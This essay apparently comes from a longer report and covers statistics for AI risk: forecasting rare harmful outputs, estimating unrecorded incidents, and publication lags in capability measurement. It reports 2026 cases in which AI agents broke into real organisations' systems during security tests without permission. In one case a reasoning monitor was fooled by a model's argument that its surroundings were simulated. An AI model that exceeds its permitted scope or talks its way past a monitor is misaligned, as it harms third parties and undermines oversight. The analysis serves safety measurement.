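On such a line, the logarithm of the worst request's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should be 2.7 for the worst of 10,000 requests and 1.8 for the worst of 100,000. Those exponents correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%. A tester who tried each of the original 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

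For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely four versions of Claude were to give a particular harmful answer, and used small samples of requests to forecast the worst case in much larger ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case in 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −log p has a log-normal distribution. The bell curve depends mainly on ordinary requests, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten highest scores.

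Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is, so the difference between the methods is important. The absolute accuracy is less impressive. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Ten points is a small sample, and Jones and colleagues gave no intervals for their forecasts. They also extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas a popular model gets billions of requests.

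The method can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, which may be high even if each request is fairly safe. For example, if each of 100,000 requests has an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

Measuring elicitation probabilities takes a lot of compute. In most of their misuse tests, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the probability of one fixed sentence per substance, although a model could give the same information in many other words. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, removed the need for this shortcut by using importance sampling. They altered a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and had another model judge which answers were harmful. They weighted each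 harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one.

For example, if half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model, the original's elicitation probability is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of about that size from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of including no harmful answer. Overall, their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

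They also showed how misleading a single answer per request can be. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most likely answer to each. When they sampled 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Rewording one request raised another small model's elicitation probability from about one in a million to 19% in the worst of 25 paraphrases, none of them written as an attack.

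The method requires access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tried it only on small models that answer without reasoning first. Their forecasting test was also easier than that of Jones and colleagues. They used 30% of a set of paraphrased requests to predict the worst case in the other 70%, which is little more than twice as many, and different wordings of the same request could appear in both parts. The study is therefore better evidence that testers can measure elicitation probabilities efficiently than that they can extrapolate them far.

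### Tests have to resemble use

Both forecasting methods and the rule of three assume that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in real use. Suppose the tests left out a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use. Clean tests give no information about that 1%, and the system might fail on all of it. The upper limit on the failure rate after 1,000 clean tests is then about 1.3% instead of 0.3%, and a hundred times as many tests of the same sort would lower it only to 1.0%.

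Schwarzer and Niekum explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) why extrapolating from the highest scores does not solve this problem. If one request in a hundred million is of a particularly dangerous kind, a test with a million requests will probably contain none, but ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the highest test scores then describes only the other requests. The tail of the score distribution may also curve, in which case even a perfectly representative test gives the wrong slope.

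They tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user requests that a public collection of chatbot conversations marks as toxic. For all eleven models, the method underestimated the risk that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. In one example, chosen because the error was large, the forecast from 250 requests was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for another 2,050, only an eightfold extrapolation. On artificial requests written from one set of instructions, the method's forecasts had tended to be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum show that random error in a line through ten points pushes forecasts upwards, which could explain this. The upward bias makes underestimates less likely when the tail is well behaved, but it did not prevent them on the toxic requests.

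Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They trained models so that results on a small set of tests would predict the worst case in a larger set, which reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. Developers would still need evidence that the improvement holds for kinds of requests that were not in the training.

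A probability for a rare behaviour therefore means little without a description of the inputs. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. Their method sets increasingly extreme thresholds and multiplies the proportions that pass each one. If 10% of prompts produce answers above some length, 10% of those exceed a greater length and 20% of those exceed the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. The method worked with as few as 200 evaluations and without access to a model's internals. But the estimates varied substantially with how the method generated prompts, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as rates in real use.

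Attackers make the assumption less likely to hold because they look for inputs the tests missed and change those inputs when a developer responds. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release so that forecasters can account for changes in use.

### A null result from nine successes

Few observations can also make it hard to show that AI does not help people do something dangerous. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, with harmless materials, on tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the best AI models of the time, and the other 76 could use only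 the internet.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (interval 0.24 to 2.62), and the difference was −1.4 percentage points (interval −9.9 to 6.9). The trial found no significant benefit from AI (one-sided p = 0.76).

The trial's results are compatible with AI having doubled a novice's chance of success, from 6.6% to about 13%, or having cut it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for a very large effect, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. The results count against an effect that large, because the difference of 21.6 percentage points is far outside the interval.

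The result was so imprecise because there were few successes. With so few in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The planning formula that gave a sample size of 75 people per group gives about 350 per group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

Partial progress gives more information than the nine completions alone, just as elicitation probabilities give more than a count of failures. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results depend on each other because nobody reaches a late step in a task without completing the earlier ones. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that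 AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test with the same result.

The models most plausibly gave a modest benefit, but this finding applies to novices using models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since later models and more skilled users could do better. A developer can therefore treat a newer model as dangerous in biology, as a precaution, without contradicting the trial.

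## Incidents that nobody records

The exact intervals for small counts allow for chance but assume that the record includes every event. Ascertainment is the share of events that are recorded. If I events happened in a period and the record contains C of them, ascertainment is a = C/I. Ten recorded incidents at 20% ascertainment mean that about 50 happened. C and I must cover the same period, so an April incident that a developer finds in July counts toward April's totals.

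Outsiders can count an incident only after somebody notices it, recognises what it is and makes it public. Ascertainment, the share of incidents that become public, is the product of the shares that get through each stage. If people notice half of all incidents, recognise 80% of those and publish half of what they recognise, ascertainment is 20%. If companies published everything they recognised, it would double to 40% without anybody detecting more. Publication alone can take months. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google learned at the end of July that its model had entered other companies' systems during a test in May, and felt that this did not require public disclosure. Google confirmed the cases on 18 September.

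### The effect on growth

Because C = a × I, the logarithm of the recorded count is the sum of the logarithms of a and I, and the growth rates add up as well:

growth of recorded events = growth of true events + growth of ascertainment

The last term disappears only when ascertainment is constant. Suppose an authority receives 100 reports in one half-year and 200 in the next, while the share of events it detects rises from 20% to 40%. There were 500 events in each half-year (100/0.2 and 200/0.4), so the apparent growth rate of 0.12 a month comes entirely from better detection. If the share had risen only to 30%, the 200 reports would represent about 667 events, a true rise of a third. Conversely, if overworked staff go from catching 40% of events to catching 20% and the number of reports stays flat, the number of events has doubled.

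The share of incidents that get recorded can't exceed 100%, which limits how much of a rise in the count better detection can explain. If 20% were recorded at first, better detection can multiply the count by five at most. Detection alone could explain a tenfold rise only if the starting share was 10% or less. Analysts seldom know the starting share, but they can often judge whether it could plausibly be that low.

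It also helps to know when detection changed. Matsuyama, Miura and Nishiura (2017), in *The transmissibility of noroviruses*, studied 9,264 outbreaks of stomach illness in Japan between 2000 and 2016. The share of outbreaks that spread from person to person had risen, which suggested a more contagious virus, but a more sensitive laboratory test had also come into wide use around 2007. They compared two models of the yearly reproduction number, one with a single jump when the test became widespread and one with the same jump plus a steady rise. The second fitted better under all three of their ways of interpreting the records, so they concluded that the virus had become more transmissible. The evidence is weaker than the fit suggests, because laboratories began using the test in 2001 and its gradual spread could have produced part of the steady rise. They also had 16 yearly values, whereas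 with only three or four quarters of AI incident counts, a jump and a trend would fit about equally well.

### Three travellers and 1,700 cases

By 16 January 2020, the authorities in Wuhan had confirmed 41 cases of the new coronavirus. Thailand had found two more in travellers from the city, and Japan had found one. The next day Imai, Dorigatti and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City*, a report from Imperial College London, used the three travellers to estimate how many cases Wuhan really had:

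total cases = cases detected abroad / p

p = (daily international travellers / population served by the airport) × days from infection to detection

About 3,301 people flew abroad from Wuhan each day, and the airport served a population of 19 million, so a resident had a 1 in 5,756 chance of flying abroad on any given day. Imai and colleagues assumed ten days between infection and detection, including five or six days of incubation. An infected person therefore had about a 1 in 576 chance of being detected abroad, and each case found there represented about 576 cases in total. Three cases give a total of about 1,727 with these rounded inputs. The published estimate was 1,723, with an interval from 427 to 4,471.

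The interval covers only chance in who travelled, and it is wide mostly because there were just three cases. Imai and colleagues varied the assumptions separately. The estimate fell to 996 if the airport served only the city's 11 million people, and rose to 2,155 if detection took eight days. With two infected travellers instead of three it was 1,149, and with four it was 2,298. The lowest limit in any of these variants was 190 cases, more than four times the 44 on record. The three travellers could not show whether Wuhan had 500 cases or 4,000, but they were good evidence that the official count was far too low. Imai and colleagues recommended extending surveillance to all hospitalised pneumonia cases in the area, and warned that sustained spread between people should not be ruled out.

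Some of the method's other assumptions could make its estimate too low or too high. It assumes that every infected traveller was detected, so the true total would be higher if foreign hospitals missed any. The true total would be lower if people flew abroad to seek treatment. The estimate also leaves out mild cases.

Five days later, a second report with the same title, *Estimating the potential total number of novel Coronavirus cases in Wuhan City* (2020), estimated 4,000 cases by 18 January (range 1,000 to 9,700). It warned against concluding that the outbreak had doubled in six days, because the number of exported cases was still very small and delays in confirming and reporting them made the two totals hard to compare. A method like this can reveal a large undercount even when it is too imprecise to measure growth.

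The same calculation would work for AI break-ins if some organisations kept logs good enough to reveal any intrusion. Suppose 2% of organisations do, and together they report three break-ins by AI agents. The estimate is 3/0.02, or 150, and the exact interval for a count of three gives a range from about 30 to 440. The true number would probably be higher than 150, because agents get into badly defended systems most easily, and the owners of those systems are the least likely to keep good logs.

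When one event causes another, the links between them can also be used to estimate how many events went unrecorded. *Measuring the unknown* (Jarvis, Gimma and colleagues, 2022) describes a method designed for the Ebola outbreak in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Investigators trace who infected each patient and check whether that person is on the list of known cases. If known and unknown patients infect the same number of people on average, the share of infectors on the list is an estimate of the share of all cases on it. If 8 of 20 infectors are on the list, the estimate is 40%, with an interval from 19% to 64%.

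In simulated outbreaks with 10 to 99 reported cases, more than 80% of the estimates were within ten percentage points of the truth. The intervals were somewhat too narrow. Estimates from real outbreaks will be too high if officials watch the contacts of known patients more closely than they watch other people.

A few AI incidents also leave traces that appear in later ones. OpenAI (2026) reported that in a British government test, one of its models reused a credential that another developer's model had left in public view. An investigator who finds such a trace can check whether anyone has recorded the incident that produced it.

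### Two detectors and their overlap

Capture-recapture comes from ecology, where researchers mark the animals they catch, release them and see how many of a second catch carry marks. Suppose one detector flags 30 events, another flags 20, and 12 events are on both lists. The second detector caught 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If the two are independent, it also caught 40% of all events, so its 20 events imply a total of

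N = 30 × 20 / 12 = 50

The lists contain 38 different events, which leaves 12 that both detectors missed. A standard approximate interval for the total runs from 42 to 69.

The estimate depends heavily on the two detectors being independent. Suppose another 50 events left no trace that either detector could pick up. The detectors would still find 30 and 20 events, with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 50 when the truth was 100. If both detectors find conspicuous events more easily than subtle ones, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high when the detectors specialise in different kinds of event, because their lists then overlap too little. For example, an overlap of 6 instead of 12 would double the estimate to 100.

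A single series of counts cannot replace the second detector. Several studies of COVID-19 and monkeypox nevertheless claimed to set limits on the number of hidden cases from case reports alone, by treating the previous period's cases as if they were people counted twice. Li, Dushoff and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating undercounts in epidemics*, worked out what this method really measures. In its simplest form, it takes the lower limit for hidden cases to be the current count squared, divided by the previous count. If the current count is C and cases grow by a factor λ per period, the previous count was C/λ and the hidden cases come to λC. The upper limit for ascertainment is then

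C / (C + λC) = 1/(1 + λ)

The true share of cases detected cancels out, so the estimate depends only on the growth rate. If cases grow by 10% per period, the method gives 48% whether the authorities detect 5% of cases or 60%. Its estimates look reasonable because any growth rate between zero and 20% gives a figure between 45% and 50%. In 80 simulated epidemics, the limits rarely included the true value. Li and colleagues stress that capture-recapture needs at least two sources that identify each case.

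That requirement is hard to meet with AI incidents. The OECD's incident monitor has two entries for a single break-in by a Meta model in the summer of 2026. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports that the model did no damage, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) reports that it altered another company's internal systems. Anyone counting entries would count this break-in twice. When descriptions differ this much, it is also easy to miss that two lists contain the same event. If an analyst missed 3 of the 12 shared events in the example, the estimate would rise from 50 to 67.

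### Severe cases come to light first

Seriously ill people are much more likely to go to hospital than mildly ill people, so early records contain too large a share of severe cases. This is called severity bias. Suppose an infection kills 10 of every 100,000 people who catch it. If hospitals identify all ten deaths but only 1% of the other infections, the records will contain 10 deaths among 1,010 cases. The apparent fatality rate will be about 1%, which is about a hundred times the true rate.

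The influenza pandemic of 2009 followed this pattern. The new strain attracted attention in Mexico through cases of severe pneumonia. In May, *Pandemic Potential of a Strain of Influenza A (H1N1)* (Fraser, Donnelly and colleagues, 2009) estimated that 0.4% of those infected had died (range 0.3% to 1.8%), after allowing for many unrecorded infections. Later that year, *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009) estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms had died (interval 0.026% to 0.096%). The estimate was 0.007% when the number of sick people came from a telephone survey instead of medical records.

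The estimates fell by a factor of nearly 60, mainly because later studies counted more of the mild cases. A review by Wong, Kelly and colleagues (2013), *Case Fatality Risk of Influenza A (H1N1pdm09)*, found the same effect across 77 estimates. Those based on laboratory-confirmed cases went as high as 13,500 deaths per 100,000, whereas those based on all infections ranged from 1 to 10. The delay between falling ill and dying can make estimates too low while an outbreak is growing, because some patients already counted as cases will die later.

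Severity bias can also help analysts recognise a change in detection. Suppose 10 severe and 1,000 minor AI incidents happen every year, and the record includes 9 of the severe ones and 2% of the minor ones, 29 in all. If monitoring then improves so that 20% of the minor ones are recorded, the record grows sevenfold to 209 incidents, while the severe share falls from 31% to 4%. An analyst who sees the total rise while the severe count stays the same should suspect better detection. The severe count is usually the safer basis for a growth rate, although it is smaller and so less precise.

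### Counting the break-ins of 2026

Besides Anthropic's four incidents, Meta confirmed one case of a model entering real systems during tests, and Google confirmed three. OpenAI's disclosure set off a chain of searches that uncovered most of these cases. On 27 July Anthropic informed Irregular, the testing company whose exercises were involved. Irregular told OpenAI of a further case on 29 July. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August, and Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like other companies' models. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that Google's three cases also came from tests run by Irregular.

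The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its discovery independently of this chain, and it found new events rather than old ones uncovered by a later search. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July while a test was still running. They found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations without permission, and contained the activity within about an hour.

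The published rates differ enormously. The table counts test runs, because AISI did so.

| Count | Runs with an event | Runs or transcripts searched | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, one exercise | 10 | 122 | 8,200 |
| Irregular, advanced simulations | not stated | not stated | fewer than 10 |
| Anthropic, July | 6 | 141,006 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic, September | 7 | about 481 million | 0.0015 |

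AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's July rate, and chance can't explain the difference, since the interval for AISI's figure runs only from 4% to 15%. The two organisations counted different things, because AISI included failed attempts and Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. The conditions also differed. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. The mix of models mattered too, since Claude Mythos 5 made up 43 of the 122 runs but accounted for nine of the ten with unsanctioned actions. The runs were also not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI's figure is a fair guide to what happens when a persistent model has internet access and a nearly impossible task, while Anthropic's is a fair guide to how often a cybersecurity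 test ends in a successful break-in.

The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argued that all the disclosures after 30 July concerned one underlying issue and were "not materially separate incidents". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward in reply: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Woodward is right about the harm, since each affected organisation suffered its own. Both ways of counting are useful for forecasting, because the rate of break-ins is the chance that a test leaves a route open multiplied by the chance that a model takes it. Counting causes helps estimate the first chance, and counting runs helps estimate the second.

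Adding up the companies' disclosures doesn't give the number of victims either, because the same victim may appear in more than one. Irregular had unknowingly given a fictional target the name of a real domain, and models from several developers attacked that domain. Irregular hasn't published a total.

### How many did the searches miss?

Anthropic's first search relied on AI agents to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agents unexpectedly missed some. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. A later, wider scan of 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

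The overlap between the two searches is weak evidence that no incidents were missed. The July search found three incidents and the wider scan found the same three plus one more, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total is 3 × 4/3 = 4. But finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with any detection probability above about 40%. The searches also weren't independent, because both relied on AI reviewers, which can share a blind spot, and Anthropic knew of all four incidents before the wider scan began. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident Anthropic considers most concerning, because the monitor accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. The scan for internet addresses is better here because it doesn't depend on how the model explains its actions.

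METR also searched its own evaluations, and METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. It didn't give the number of runs, so the rule of three can't give an upper limit on the rate.

The disclosures give a minimum number of incidents and a rough rate for particular kinds of test. They are almost no help in judging whether such incidents are becoming more frequent, because nearly all the searches began within a few weeks of each other. To estimate growth, the developers would have to group the incidents by the month they happened, divide each month's count by the number of comparable runs that month, and show that they had searched every month equally thoroughly.

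### Vulnerabilities, breaches and incident databases

Larger collections of data have the same problem. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-November 2026, the number of software vulnerabilities recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. A vulnerability exists from the day somebody writes the faulty code, often years before anyone finds it. The count therefore measures how quickly people find flaws, and the total number of flaws could have stayed the same or even fallen while the count rose.

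The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4% while the total doubled, so the number of exploited flaws also doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If AI had mostly added obscure flaws of no use to attackers, the share should have dropped towards 0.7%. Either attackers are exploiting more flaws or defenders have become better at noticing when they do, and we can't tell which from these counts. The figure for 2026 may also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws recorded in the autumn.

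Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold. Better reporting could explain the whole rise only if companies reported no more than about one breach in eight in the spring and every one in October. Japan has required companies to report such breaches since 2022, so a new law does not explain the rise either. At least part of the rise is probably real, but its size is less certain because an attack on one supplier can lead many of its customers to file separate reports.

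Unnoticed changes in ascertainment, the share of incidents that get recorded, can add up to large errors over several years. A January 2026 forecast projected that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, would record 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030. Its model assumes exponential growth with a change of pace around 2021, and it explicitly predicts recorded incidents, not all harm. If ascertainment rose by 20% a year, that alone would multiply the count by 2.5 over five years, and true incidents would grow only 2.4- to 4.4-fold. One person compiles half of the database's reports, so ascertainment could also drop if the compilers fell behind. If it dropped by 10% a year, the same forecast would imply a 10- to 19-fold rise in true incidents.

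The forecasters tested their model on the years 2022 to 2024. It didn't always beat a forecast that simply continued the recent average, but it did much better than that forecast in 2024, when recorded incidents surged. Such a test can't reveal a drift in the share of incidents that get recorded, because the forecast and the outcome both count only recorded incidents.

### What reporting laws change

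Reporting laws mostly affect incidents that somebody has already noticed. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering them. The law defines these incidents narrowly, as deaths and injuries from a loss of control or from stolen models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their own developer to evade its controls in a way that markedly raises such a risk. The break-ins of 2026 probably didn't meet this definition. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so for now the law adds nothing to the public count.

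The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Serious incidents include death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports under both laws will therefore cover severe cases far more completely than minor ones, and may omit near misses entirely.

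A third law affects the vulnerability figures. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. If the exploited share rises above 1.4% in 2027, some of the increase may come from this requirement. Analysts at least know when it began and can allow for a jump at that point, as Matsuyama and colleagues did with the new laboratory test.

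None of these laws can reveal an incident that nobody has noticed. Requiring victims to report would not have revealed the break-ins at the organisations that Anthropic first contacted, because those organisations had not noticed them. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can even discourage a company from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires a minimum level of monitoring.

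### Reading a random sample of logs

An auditor who reads randomly chosen logs, regardless of whether a monitor flagged them, can estimate the true rate of violations and the share that the monitor catches. Suppose the auditor reads 3,000 randomly chosen test runs and finds 30 in which a model went beyond its permitted scope. The estimated rate is 1%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.4%. If the developer's monitor had flagged 12 of those 30, it catches an estimated 40% of violations, with an interval from 23% to 59%. These estimates don't require detectors to be independent, provided the auditor recognises every violation in the sample.

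Random sampling works poorly for very rare events. The wider scan at Anthropic left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If auditors read 30,000 of them at random and found nothing, the rate could still be as high as one incident in 10,000 by the rule of three, or about 47,000 incidents in total. Sampling works better when auditors read more transcripts where the danger is greatest, such as tests with internet access and no permitted solution, and fewer elsewhere. They can then estimate the total across all the logs by weighting each finding by the inverse of its chance of selection.

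Even a concentrated sample may miss severe incidents, so developers can plant known examples in the logs and count how many their monitors find. A monitor that finds 45 of 50 has an estimated detection rate of 90% for incidents like the planted ones, with an interval from 78% to 97%. Real incidents may be harder to spot than the planted ones. Anthropic ran a small version of this test when it checked its newer monitors against its own past incidents.

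An audit can measure growth in violations even if the auditors miss some. If they read a random sample of the same size every quarter, with the same instructions and the same care, they could overlook half of the violations each time and still get the growth rate right. AI reviewers could make such audits much cheaper, but a better reviewer would find a larger share of the violations, which could be mistaken for growth. Each time the auditors replace a reviewer, they should have the new one reread some of the old sample.

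## The gap between the latest measurement and the best existing model

Even an audit that caught every violation would describe only the past. In a growing outbreak, many of the people infected this week have yet to fall ill, and most of those who will die are still alive. Statisticians call this right truncation. The data stop today, so they leave out every event whose delay has not yet ended. The newest part of a series is therefore the least complete. AI measurements have the same gap, because months can pass between finishing a model and publishing its test results.

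### How growth magnifies a delay

Britton and Scalia Tomba (2019), in *Estimation in emerging epidemics*, calculated how far such delays distort early estimates. Suppose a fraction p of reported patients eventually die, and let h(s) be the distribution of the time s this takes. In an epidemic growing at rate r, the number of new patients s days ago was e^(−rs) times today's number. Today's deaths come from these earlier, smaller groups, so the ratio of deaths to cases settles at

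p × ∫ e^(−rs) h(s) ds

If the delays follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the integral equals 1/(1 + rμ).

In the West African Ebola epidemic, patients who died did so after about nine days on average. If cases double every 20 days, the growth rate r is 0.0347 a day and the factor is 1/(1 + 0.0347 × 9), or 0.76. Dividing deaths by cases would then give 53% for a disease that kills 70% of patients. If cases doubled every five days, with the same delay and fatality rate, it would give 31%.

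Counting only patients who have died or recovered gives an estimate of 74%, which is about 5% too high. Survivors took about 17 days to recover, so deaths enter the count sooner than recoveries. An analyst can instead multiply the crude ratio by 1 + rμ, which requires a good estimate of the delay.

Early data bias estimates of delays as well. In one of Britton and Scalia Tomba's examples, an average of 15 days passes between a person's infection and the infections that person causes. Recently infected people outnumber those infected long ago, which makes short intervals overrepresented, so investigators who trace patients back to their sources would find an average of only 12.6 days. An analyst who combined that figure with the correct growth rate would estimate R at 1.57 instead of 1.7. Anyone who averages the delays of published AI evaluations risks a similar error, because the slowest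 evaluations have not been published yet.

### From training to publication

After a developer trains a model, it starts using the model internally, outsiders test it, and somebody publishes the results. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. The model existed before 23 September, since METR had tested an early snapshot. Anthropic's release announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), also published on 9 November, mentions software migrations that the model had already helped Anthropic's engineers complete.

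Outside testing takes up little of the delay. METR had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). It again had ten business days for Claude Opus 5.5, and used five tasks (METR, 2026). Writing the report can also be quick. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and METR published its report a week later. The 47 days for Mythos 5.2 are probably due more to the release schedule, because METR's summary was part of the documentation that Anthropic published with the model.

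Reviews of a developer's own risk assessment have taken longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered models from 15 July and came out on 5 November, 113 days later. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Anthropic had already announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, by the time that review came out on 8 May.

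Anthropic could read METR's texts before publication, so these delays mostly affect governments, other companies and the public.

### How far ahead the best model is

If an ability doubles every D months and the latest figure describes a model that was the best L months ago, the best model today is ahead by a factor of about

2^(L/D)

A doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) lies between METR's January estimates of 89 and 131 days. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, during a six-month delay. If the published time horizon is 10 hours, the best existing model's time horizon is probably about 32 hours.

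| Delay | Doubling in 89 days | Doubling in 3.6 months | Doubling in 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 days | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 113 days | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |

These factors are averages, but ability advances in steps. There is no gap until a developer finishes a better model, and then a large one may open at once. A published figure also becomes more out of date until a new one replaces it. On 8 November, METR's latest published summary for a Mythos model was from 1 September, although METR had finished observing the successor more than six weeks earlier.

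Extending METR's trend line to today's date removes only part of the gap. METR plots models by release date, so the line estimates the ability of a model released today. If developers finish their models two months before releasing them, the best internal model is ahead of the line by a factor of about 1.5.

A constant delay does not change the estimated growth rate, but the public series can miss a recent speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times once the data included recent internal models. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty, as Bot Mutiny gives an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the higher figure. The internal models matter more for the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the first Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged pace,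 but that this reading is hard to defend once the internal models are included.

Epidemiologists deal with truncation by nowcasting, which means estimating the present total from incomplete reports. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) similarly estimated Mythos's time horizon on 7 April, before METR had measured it. Across 14 reasoning models, a combined score from other benchmarks had closely tracked METR's time horizons (R² = 0.977), and Donahue used this relationship to estimate a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. The method is fast, but this estimate was an extrapolation, because the longest horizon METR had measured was 12 hours, for Opus 4.6, and that measurement was very uncertain.

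METR has also allowed for models that do not exist yet. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected a rough upper bound on benchmark performance over the next six months, based on the pace of the past few years and assuming no surprising breakthroughs in algorithms and no unusual jump in computing power. How much protection this gives depends on the pace, since six months of progress multiplies horizons by 1.8 if they double every seven months, but by 3.2 if they double every 3.6 months.

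### What the testers failed to draw out

A published figure can understate a model's ability even on the day of the test, because a failure may only mean that the testers used a poor prompt or the wrong tools. A genuine success proves that the model can do the task, so apart from luck and cheating, the test gives a lower bound on ability.

Recent measurements of the shortfall are scarce. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical progress between April and December 2025 came from harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. It names Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which METR did not use for its regular time-horizon measurements. But METR tested both separately in *Measuring Time Horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) and found no clear gain over its own default harness.

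Six percentage points on METR's suite roughly double the time horizon, so a harness that added six points would be worth 3.6 months of progress at the doubling time used above. Combined with a six-month delay, it would put the best existing model's time horizon at 6.3 times the published figure, compared with 3.2 times from the delay alone. Testers have little time to find such improvements in ten business days, whereas users and attackers can keep looking for as long as they have access to the model.

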